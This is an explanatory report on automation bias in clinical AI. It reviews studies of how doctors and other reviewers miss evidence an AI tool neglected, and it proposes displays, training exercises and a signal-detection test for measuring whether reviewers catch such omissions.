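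In Miller's example, the software narrows seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion to three. For basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, it lists the lesion's colour, location on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding as supporting evidence. The asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can examine the other two diagnoses in the same way before deciding.

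For the woman with pneumonia, the entry for amoxicillin would show that guidance lists it first for mild cases and that a letter records a severe reaction to penicillin. The entry for doxycycline would show that guidance lists it for patients with a penicillin allergy. A doctor comparing the two would see the conflict even if they had not suspected an allergy.

Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it did best. Trainees who fixated on one explanation did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. This supports giving people contrary evidence, but the study tested how people reason, not whether a display can make them reason that way.

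### Weight of evidence

One way to measure how strongly a fact counts for or against a hypothesis is its weight of evidence, which Miller mentions among the existing tools that evaluative AI could use. For a hypothesis $h$ and a piece of evidence $e$, the weight is

$$W(h:e)=\log_{10}\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \text{not } h)}.$$

The weight is positive if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true, negative if it is less likely, and zero if it is equally likely either way. Adding the weights to the logarithm of the original odds gives the logarithm of the new odds.

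The hypothesis in this example is that the woman has a genuine penicillin allergy, and the probabilities are invented. Suppose 1% of patients have such an allergy. The allergy field is blank for 50% of patients with the allergy and 95% of those without it. A letter describing a severe reaction exists for 4% of patients with the allergy and 0.02% of those without it.

| | Calculation | Contribution |
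|---|---|---|
| Original odds | log(1/99) | −2.00 |
| Blank allergy field | log(0.50/0.95) | −0.28 |
| Letter about a severe reaction | log(0.04/0.0002) | +2.30 |

The total is just above zero, which corresponds to a probability of about 52%. Without the letter, the probability would be about 0.5%. The letter is much stronger evidence for an allergy than the blank field is against one.

We can add the weights like this only if the blank field and the letter are independent, both among patients with the allergy and among those without it. A photocopy of the letter should add no weight, because it contains no new information. The calculation also doesn't determine which drug to prescribe, since a doctor should avoid amoxicillin even if the probability of an allergy is far below 52%.

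### Objections to showing both sides

A system can't display evidence it never found, and this is the most serious objection to using these displays to detect neglected evidence. Suppose the probabilities in the formula come from the pneumonia tool. If the tool can't read the letter, the letter can't change the tool's estimate of an allergy, so the letter gets zero weight and doesn't appear on the screen. A doctor might then trust a column headed "evidence against" that lacks the most important item. To prevent this, the display would need probabilities from outside the tool, such as from clinical studies, and a search of the whole record.

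Evidence on both sides also takes longer to read than a recommendation. Three antibiotics with four points for and four against each would fill 24 lines. Miller acknowledges that his approach is unlikely to reduce mental effort, and that people who ignore explanations might ignore this evidence too. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when the person has time to explore the options. A prescription for mild pneumonia is usually routine, but a doctor can't tell in advance which patient has the dangerous letter.

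People may also say they want this kind of help and then dislike using it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 whether they would prefer a friend who gives answers or one who critiques their ideas, only three chose the friend who gives answers. But he cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on measures that made people think harder, such as having them decide before they saw the AI's recommendation. These measures slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked them least.

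### A case study in an infant clinic

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes an 18-month study of a Norwegian development team that had built software to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The team tested the software with three clinicians and nine infants, and showed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further care.

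The software first gave a single risk score. When it gave a 1% risk for an infant who slightly worried the clinicians, one of them asked to see what the model had detected. The developers then added a graph of the risk in each five-second window, so that clinicians could replay particular parts of the video and compare the prediction with their own judgement.

For the eighth infant, the software gave a risk of 76%, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" one clinician said. She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely.

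The graph helped clinicians look for evidence they might have overlooked, but it may be less useful for finding evidence the software missed. When the graph for another infant rose in the last 30 seconds, the clinicians went straight to that part. A sign the software had missed would probably be in a low part of the graph, which they had less reason to replay. The clinicians had some protection against missing such signs because they had already examined each infant themselves. The study included only nine infants and did not check whose assessments were right, so it shows that clinicians used the graph but not that it improved their decisions.

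### An experiment with fact-checking

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 208 online participants were given eight claims each. For each claim, participants saw an AI system's verdict, its certainty and boxes that opened the two documents it had used. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Two groups also saw written explanations, either of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty.

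Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of decisions, more than any other source of information. Without a written explanation, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Only 57% did so with explanations of the verdict and 55% with explanations of the uncertainty, so the explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading.

The explanations did not measurably increase reliance on wrong advice. Participants accepted 35.5% of wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5% with explanations of the verdict and 32.1% with explanations of the uncertainty, and the differences were not statistically significant. The explanations referred to specific passages in the documents, which may have helped people notice errors without reading everything.

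People opened the documents often, which also suggests that a display should put the evidence itself on the screen. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. But two short documents are much easier to inspect than a patient's record. Since the AI had used both documents, the experiment also could not show whether people would notice if it had ignored a third document.

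### When citations replace checking

A dermatology study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026), shows how displayed evidence can also make a wrong answer harder to resist. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches medical texts, along with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and decided whether to change their own.

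Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Whether they changed their minds depended strongly on how they had rated the citations.

| Physician's decision | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a wrong answer with CORA's right one | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

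Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without establishing it. Physicians may then rely on the citation instead of checking. Trusting an apparently supportive citation was often sensible, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others. But the same habit leaves physicians poorly protected when a passage only appears to support the answer.

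The study does not show that the citations caused the errors. The researchers did not vary the quality of the citations or show any group answers without them. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated its citations more generously. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions.

CORA also displayed only the passages that its language model cited, so it could have left out a passage that contradicted the answer. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with evidence that supports them, evidence that merely matches the topic, evidence that contradicts them, or no evidence. The contradictory version would directly test whether contrary evidence helps physicians keep a right answer.

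### What the rules require

US guidance and EU law both address what reviewers should be able to see or do, but neither specifically requires a list of unused evidence. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains when decision support software is not legally a medical device. One condition is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by identifying the required inputs, describing how they built and validated the software, and having it show relevant patient information and any unknowns, such as missing or corrupted data. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation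 bias, interpret the output correctly, and override the output or stop the system. These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, which include medical devices.

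## Working procedures and training for reviewers

A hospital that buys an AI tool often can't change what the tool displays, but it can decide when reviewers see the output, what they must do beforehand and how they practise.

### When to show the marks

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested three ways of showing volunteers the red boxes that software draws around suspicious parts of a mammogram. The boxes appeared with the image, after the volunteer had searched the image and answered, or after the volunteer had answered but only if they asked for them. In the last two cases, volunteers could change their answer after seeing the boxes.

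Each of the two experiments had 20 volunteers, none of them trained to read mammograms. They judged 1,000 images in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. As in the earlier mammogram experiments by Kunar and colleagues, the software put a box on the cancer in 60 of these 100 images, put the box in the wrong place in 20, and showed no box in the other 20. It also put a box on a quarter of the images without cancer.

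Volunteers who could choose whether to see the software's boxes asked for them on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared immediately. The increase was clearest for cancers that the software would have marked correctly. But they raised fewer false alarms, 17% compared with 30%.

Volunteers missed 21% of the cancers when the boxes appeared after an unaided search, compared with 29% when they appeared from the start, and false alarms did not rise significantly. The gain came from images with a misplaced box. For cancers with no box, which most closely resemble evidence an AI ignored, the difference could have been due to chance. For correctly marked cancers, showing the boxes later raised the miss rate from 6% to 11%. Kunar suggests that people who had already decided there was no cancer were more willing to dismiss the box.

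The best order therefore depends on how often the software marks cancers correctly. The unaided search raised the miss rate for correctly marked cancers by 5 percentage points. Since it lowered the overall miss rate by 8 points, it must have lowered the rate for the other cancers by roughly 15 to 28 points, depending on whether the average gives equal weight to each cancer or to each of the three kinds of image. If software marked 90% of cancers correctly, the increase for those cancers would add 4.5 points to the overall miss rate, while the reduction for the other 10% would remove at most 2.8, so the order that helped in the experiment would lead to more missed cancers. On these figures, that order stops helping once the software correctly marks somewhere between 74% and 85% of cancers.

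People may also search less carefully on their own when they know that help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than when no marks would follow. Kunar thinks the lower miss rate counts against this worry. However, every condition in the two experiments included the software, so the volunteers may still have searched less than people working alone. They did not make up for it on the second look, which averaged 0.52 seconds, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first.

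### Why marks on request helped radiologists

An earlier study found a clear advantage for showing marks on request rather than automatically. In *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013) had nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 examinations twice, once with automatic prompts and once with marks that appeared only when the reader clicked on a suspicious spot. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, the detection rates were 84% with prompts (67 of 80 cancers) and 91% with marks on request (73 of 80).

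Requests worked differently in the two studies. Kunar's volunteers could ask to see everything the software had marked on an image they had already judged, but they usually did not. The radiologists asked about one spot that already worried them. If the software had marked it, they saw its outline and a score for how suspicious it was. The automatic prompts showed outlines without scores, so some of the advantage of asking may have come from the score.

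The automatic marks also appeared at different times in the two studies. Kunar's appeared with the image, but Hupse and colleagues had readers record their findings before seeing the prompts. They were therefore comparing marks on request with prompts shown after an unaided reading, the order that did best in Kunar's experiments. On an accuracy measure that covers only low false-alarm rates, readers scored 0.57 both unaided and with prompts, and 0.62 with marks on request.

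The readers also differed. Hupse and colleagues argue that radiologists often miss a mass because they misjudge a spot they have seen, and that a second opinion about that spot can correct the error. Kunar's volunteers were students looking for rarer cancers, which appeared in 10% of images rather than 40%, and they may have failed more often to look in the right place.

Showing a system's marks on request adds little reading time. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010), an earlier test of this kind of system, reading took 85.9 seconds per case with it and 84.7 without. But a request can help only with something the reviewer already suspects; for example, a doctor who hasn't thought of allergies won't ask the pneumonia tool about them.

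### Judging first when the AI flags nothing

In their account of AI omission trust, Karraz and Shahin object to independent judgement, but their objection applies only to rules limited to flagged cases. It does not apply to Kunar's procedure, in which volunteers searched every image before seeing any software output, including those where the software drew no box.

A rule that applies to every case guarantees that reviewers search, but they may not find more of what the software missed. Kunar's result for cancers without a box was inconclusive.

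Other remedies can depend on the AI's output less obviously. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Lahore University of Management Sciences' registry entry for a trial that began in 2026, describes showing physicians a reminder of ChatGPT-5.1's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case alongside its advice. The colours could direct attention to doubtful answers. But if the pneumonia tool never opened the penicillin letter, the letter cannot have lowered its confidence in amoxicillin, and a reassuring colour could make the doctor less likely to look at the letter.

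Reviewers also have to base their unaided judgement on the right material. If the junior doctor considers only the fever, the X-ray and the blood test, they will choose amoxicillin too, and the tool's agreement will then seem to confirm the choice. The doctor has to search the record, including the scans, before deciding.

Making a judgment before seeing advice can lead people to resist good advice as well as bad. *Who Goes First?* (Chappidi, 2022) reports a study of 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

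People who answer before seeing the AI's answer can still be swayed by bad advice. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, every physician answered first, and many still gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. For diagnosis in general, the order may matter less than having the AI at all. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion before or after forming their own. That average result doesn't show how either order affected the cases in which the AI had left something out.

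### Cognitive forcing and its cost

Psychologists use the term cognitive forcing for measures that interrupt a quick judgement at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such measures in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar.

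A simulated AI suggested ingredient replacements and explained them. For a quarter of the meals, the researchers made it miss the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so it recommended replacing a different one. The missed ingredient was not in the AI's list, but participants could see it in the photograph. The errors therefore began as omissions, although participants who followed the advice also accepted a wrong recommendation.

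Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while the AI was supposedly processing the image.

| Share of decisions that identified the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

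Forcing more than tripled the share of right choices on meals where the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those meals. Across all meals, forcing made no measurable difference. Since the AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, these figures imply that when it was right, people with forcing identified the ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw the advice at once. So part of the gain may have come from people trusting the AI less in general, as in the veterinary study.

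Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing helped people find the overlooked ingredient whether or not they enjoyed mental effort, but only those who enjoyed it became significantly better at choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement.

The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly in effect, but they take very different amounts of time. A doctor who approves 60 prescriptions a day would lose half an hour to 30-second waits, while a button adds only a click. Making one's own decision first takes as long as the decision itself. In the case of the woman with pneumonia, that includes the time to open eleven years of scanned documents.

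Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving time by using cognitive forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision, and by considering the AI's uncertainty when choosing those cases. That could work for errors where the AI is unsure, but the AI may be confident even when it has left a letter unread. A hospital could instead choose cases by facts that don't depend on the AI's judgement, such as a new penicillin prescription for a patient whose record contains unopened scans. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule, but reviewers would spend the extra time on cases where a missed allergy would do the most harm.

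### Warning people about automation errors

Aviation researchers were among the first to test whether training reduces these errors. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a simulated flight in which students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Some students had an automated aid that announced all but six of the 100 events requiring a response. They missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without the aid missed 0.18. Overall, students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events.

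In a second experiment, 144 students flew alone or in pairs after one of three kinds of training. The trainers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and told another that they must. They taught the third group about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, and told them they needed to check every instruction. In half of the sessions, the word "Verify" appeared beside each instruction.

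| Training | Average commission errors, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
| Must check | 3.31 |
| Taught about both kinds of error | 2.59 |

Teaching people about the errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed but did not measurably reduce omissions, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all the groups. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same results when they published the experiment in a journal.

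The word "Verify" appeared only beside an instruction, so it could not have reminded anyone of an event that the aid failed to announce. A rule that depends on a flag has the same weakness. The lesson about omissions avoided it, because the trainers told students to watch the instruments even when the aid announced nothing. The students apparently knew what to do but did not do it often enough. However, about half of the participants made no omission errors, so the training had less room to reduce them.

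Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error. Hospitals that rely on a second reviewer may have the same problem. But both students in a pair watched the same screen, and the co-pilot also had arithmetic to do, so a pharmacist who opens the record separately might do better.

### Letting people experience a miss

Practice with an aid that sometimes fails has produced a better result for omissions. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

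The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to check the system themselves. During training, the aid worked perfectly for one group but missed two of the ten faults for the other. These students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute session how well they had done.

All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. Of those who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The group that had experienced misses also looked at the instruments more often while everything seemed fine, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

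When the aid later missed another fault, the two groups did about equally well. Only 22% of the students who had received just the warning overlooked it, so they seem to have learned from a single miss during the test what the others had learned in training. On a ward, that first miss could kill a patient. Doctors may also never learn from it, because a broken life-support system soon shows up on the instruments, whereas a doctor may never find out that a patient's record contained an allergy letter.

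The practice did not help students reject false diagnoses. About 74% of them accepted a wrong one at the end of the test, with no clear difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory with the opposite pattern. In that experiment, practice with false diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm. A course in which trainees correct only an AI's false statements may therefore do little to help them notice its omissions.

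The experiment analysed only 23 people and tested them straight after training. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias in experts or beginners. The spacecraft result is compatible with that if "prevent" means "remove completely", since almost a fifth of the students with practice still overlooked each fault the automation missed. But even part of the fall from 80% to 18% would be well worth having in a hospital.

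### Trials with doctors and medical students

Recent trials show that general training in AI does not protect doctors from AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

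Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors probably did more harm to those who read them. The main results combine all the planted errors, so they include no separate figure for omissions.

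*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching exercise with 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. The exercise had no comparison group, and the scores do not separate omissions from false statements.

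Students whose answers improved and students whose answers got worse both rated the AI's influence on them higher than students whose accuracy did not change. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. An exercise of this kind therefore needs someone to tell the students the right answer.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in the treatment of severe infection, recommends that clinicians practise with deliberately wrong AI advice and make their own assessment first. The advice is sensible, but the best direct evidence on omissions still comes from a study of 23 engineering students working with a simulated spacecraft.

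### A training exercise

The evidence suggests an exercise that a hospital could build around cases like the woman with pneumonia. The trainers would choose real or invented records and plant omissions in some of the AI outputs, so that they know what is missing. Each case would then take five steps:

1. The trainee reads why the patient came to hospital, without seeing the AI's output, and lists what could change the treatment. For pneumonia, the list might include severity, allergies, kidney function and other medicines.
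2. The trainee views the output, which recommends amoxicillin and shows bars for the fever, the X-ray and the white cell count.
3. The trainee marks everything on the list that the output does not account for. Here that would be allergies, kidney function and other medicines.
4. The trainee looks for each marked item in the record, including the scans, and then approves or changes the prescription.
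5. The trainer reveals what the output left out, where the evidence was and what it should have changed.

Nobody has tested the five steps together. Researchers have tested making a judgement before seeing the output, which is part of step 1, but their participants gave an answer rather than writing a list. The use of a list is inferred from evidence that people are poor at noticing a missing branch in a diagram, and that LLM judges find more omissions when they check a fact list than when they answer an open question. People may not benefit from a list as LLM judges do. Step 3, which is also untested, will not help a trainee who forgets to list allergies.

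The evidence for step 4 mostly shows how it can fail. When trainers only told Skitka's students that they must check, the students did not follow significantly fewer wrong instructions. Looking at the right information is not always enough either, since about 20% of the engineering students who accepted the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. The exercise is meant to improve on a general instruction by giving the trainee particular items to find, but whether this works is unknown.

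Step 5 has the best support. Bahner and colleagues let their students experience missed faults and also gave them feedback on their performance, so they can't say how much each contributed. Hayden and colleagues' results suggest that without feedback, many trainees would not know whether the AI had helped or misled them.

The training cases should cover each way the hospital's software can fail, because practice with one kind of failure may not carry over to another. They should include missing alerts, summaries that leave out a fact, and recommendations that ignore evidence. Some cases should contain no errors, or trainees may learn to reject every output. Pesapane advises radiologists to write one line whenever they overrule the AI or it overrules them, and such a log could supply realistic cases. The log would contain only the omissions that somebody noticed, so trainers would still have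 to search old records for others.

A hospital would also have to decide how often to repeat the exercise. Bahner and colleagues measured the benefit within hours of the training, and a doctor may go months between patients whose records contain something as important as the penicillin letter.

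## Testing whether reviewers can find neglected evidence

A hospital that adopts a new display or training exercise needs to know whether its reviewers then catch more neglected evidence. Few of the reader studies described earlier can show this, because most measured how AI changed people's decisions and did not examine what the AI had overlooked. A purpose-built test could do so, and most of its parts already exist in psychology, educational testing and airport security.

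### Building the cases

Each case starts with a patient record containing one decisive piece of evidence, such as the penicillin letter in the record of the woman with pneumonia. The researchers prepare three AI outputs for each record. In one, the tool used the letter and recommends doxycycline. In another, it neglected the letter and recommends amoxicillin. In the third, it misread the letter, so it describes the old reaction as nausea and recommends amoxicillin.

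The neglected and misread versions lead to the same wrong prescription, but only the misread version contains a false statement. Comparing them would show whether reviewers miss omissions more often than false statements about the same fact. Neither the prescribing experiment nor the study of drafted messages could establish this.

Researchers have to confirm with an input-change test that the tool neglected the letter. In the sixty-run example, any amoxicillin recommendation made with the scanned letter would count as neglecting it, because removing the letter barely changed the results. For the version that used the evidence, the researchers could take one of the runs that avoided amoxicillin when the allergy was typed at the top. Reviewers would see the same record, including the scanned letter, with every version. To test summaries, the researchers would remove a fact from a complete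 note, which is difficult because traces of the fact often remain.

A reviewer who saw the same patient twice would remember the letter, so the researchers rotate the versions between groups:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Used | Neglected | Misread |
| Group B | Neglected | Misread | Used |
| Group C | Misread | Used | Neglected |

Every patient then appears in every version, so a difference between versions can't arise because some records are harder than others. A comparison group should treat the same patients without AI, as in the prescribing experiment.

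Suppose each reviewer sees 30 patients in this rotation, ten in each version, plus ten more for whom the tool made no error. Then 20 of the 40 cases are sound. Amoxicillin should be the right choice in some of the extra cases, because otherwise reviewers could spot the errors from the name of the drug. For example, one patient might have an old allergy label that a later test dose disproved. A reviewer who rejects amoxicillin for that patient has raised a false alarm.

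The researchers then randomly assign reviewers to the displays or courses being compared. If reviewers chose for themselves, the most careful ones might all pick the new course. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between a person having access to the relevant cues and noticing them. To measure noticing, the test must let reviewers open the letter the same way they would at work.

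### Asking for the missing item

For each case, reviewers approve or change the recommendation. If they think it fails to reflect something in the record, they name the item and the document that contains it. They get no credit for saying only that something seems wrong. The graders should not know which display or course a reviewer had. Clinicians should judge unexpected answers, because a reviewer may find a real omission that the researchers overlooked.

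Reviewers could still try to beat the test by writing "allergy" every time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar problem with job tests that allow AI, where a candidate can submit the AI's answer. It recommends working out how well the best low-effort strategy would score before using a question. If allergies were the neglected item in half of the neglect cases, someone who always wrote "allergy" would be right in half of them. Spreading the omissions over allergies, kidney function, drug interactions and old test results would lower that score. The sound cases would expose the strategy either way, because the reviewer would report a neglected allergy where there was none.

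| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of neglect cases that the reviewer flags |
| False-alarm rate | Share of sound cases that the reviewer flags |
| Correct naming | Share of neglect cases in which the reviewer names the neglected item |
| Sources opened | Whether the reviewer opened the decisive document, and how many others |
| Time | Minutes from opening the case to the final decision |
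| Final decision | Share of cases in which the patient would receive safe treatment |

Together, these measures help identify where a review failed. A reviewer who never opened the letter needs a reason to search, while one who opened it and still approved amoxicillin may have skimmed it or not known that amoxicillin is a penicillin. If a new display raises detection but doubles the time per case, the hospital has to decide whether it can spare that time.

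### Separating skill from suspicion

Reviewers can raise their detection rate by flagging more cases. Signal detection theory separates this readiness to flag from the ability to tell neglect cases from sound ones. It assumes that each case gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Neglect cases tend to seem more suspicious than sound ones, but the impressions from the two groups form overlapping bell curves of equal width. The reviewer flags every case above some threshold.

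The distance between the centres of the two curves is called d′ (pronounced "d prime"), and the position of the threshold is called the criterion, *c*. With *H* as the detection rate and *F* as the false-alarm rate,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A reviewer who flags sound cases as often as neglect cases has a d′ of 0. A negative *c* means the reviewer flags readily, and a positive *c* means they need more convincing.

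Suppose two groups of reviewers get these results:

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Group 2 | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |

Group 2 catches more neglected evidence but is worse at telling the two kinds of case apart. If group 1 lowered its threshold until it also caught 80%, the formula predicts a false-alarm rate of 40%, compared with group 2's 50%.

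A hospital might still prefer group 2 if a miss could kill someone and a false alarm wastes a minute. The choice also depends on how common neglect is. In 1,000 cases, 20 of which involve neglected evidence, group 2 would catch 16 and group 1 would catch 12. But group 2 would raise 490 false alarms, compared with 196 for group 1. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes a related point using a model of how people decide whether to accept an AI's advice. In that model, a general tendency to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate.

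The formula doesn't work when a rate is exactly 0 or 100%, because *z* is then infinite. A common remedy is to replace 0 with 1/(2*N*) and 100% with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of cases. A reviewer with no false alarms in 20 sound cases would then get a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses this remedy in its summary of visual search experiments.

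The researchers should calculate d′ from the reviewers' flags and report separately how often reviewers correctly named the neglected item. If they counted only correctly named items as detections, a reviewer who flagged half of all cases at random would correctly name fewer than half of the items and get a negative d′, as if the reviewer had done worse than chance.

People's threshold for reporting a finding can change without a change in their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a certain theme linked some of the words in a set of 16. Some people had no AI, some received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence before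 they reported a theme, with a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people without AI. People who only explored the evidence showed no significant shift. Each person made ten judgements in the main test, so the results describe groups much better than individuals.

### How many cases the test needs

To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence, researchers need about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

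independent cases. If reviewers catch about 30% of neglected evidence and the researchers want to know this to within 10 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.01, or about 81. The false-alarm rate needs its own sample. For a rate of 20% and the same margin, that means about 62 sound cases.

One reviewer's judgements are not independent, because a careful person tends to be careful throughout. If each reviewer judges *k* neglect cases and any two of those judgements have a correlation of *ρ*, researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*. With ten cases per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the test needs about 154 judgements, or 16 reviewers.

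Adding reviewers doesn't make up for having too few patients. If all 16 reviewers saw the same ten omissions, the result would depend heavily on how obvious those ten were. Peh and colleagues describe the same problem in educational tests, where a person's score varies so much with the tasks they get that a dependable score requires many tasks.

Comparing two displays takes far more people than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, researchers need about 350 independent judgements in each group. With the same correction, that comes to 67 reviewers per group. A hospital that can recruit only 20 could still detect a very large improvement, such as the one Bahner and colleagues found after letting students experience missed faults.

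### Why agreement with the AI is not enough

Many studies of clinical AI measure how often people agree with its advice, and count it as a success when they accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that researchers depend too much on such measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. They give four reasons:

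- Doctors often follow part of a recommendation, which a choice between accepting and rejecting can't record.
- A study usually shows the AI's advice while the doctor is considering a case, whereas the same software in a hospital might send alerts or sort the queue.
- The AI's task may be only part of what the doctor is trying to do. A wrong diagnosis might still lead a doctor to order a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient.
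- People find uses for AI that its designers did not plan, such as explaining a decision to a colleague.

Agreement with the AI is a particularly poor measure of whether someone has found neglected evidence. Suppose a doctor wants a broader antibiotic for the woman with pneumonia, so he rejects amoxicillin and prescribes co-amoxiclav. In a study of reliance, this would count as rejecting wrong advice, but co-amoxiclav contains amoxicillin, so the patient would still receive a penicillin. Another doctor might approve amoxicillin on condition that a nurse first asks about allergies. This would count as over-reliance, although the question might well prevent the reaction.

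The proposed test handles both cases by recording the whole plan and checking whether the patient would be safe. It should also run in the hospital's usual software and show the output when reviewers would normally see it. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest letting radiologists write their diagnosis as free text, as they would for a real patient. Prescribers could write ordinary orders.

Asking reviewers to name the missing item in every case makes the test less realistic, because the question reminds them to look for it. The researchers could instead ask a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and, for the other half, look for the missing item in the orders and notes. The first group would show how well people can find neglected evidence, and the second how often they look for it unprompted.

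Sivaraman and colleagues make an argument rather than report an experiment, and they do not want researchers to abandon reliance measures. They argue that wrong advice can lead to useful action, but this applies less to omissions, since a recommendation that leaves out the allergy gives the doctor little reason to order anything extra. The test would also not reveal unexpected uses of the tool, so researchers would have to watch and interview clinicians at work to find them.

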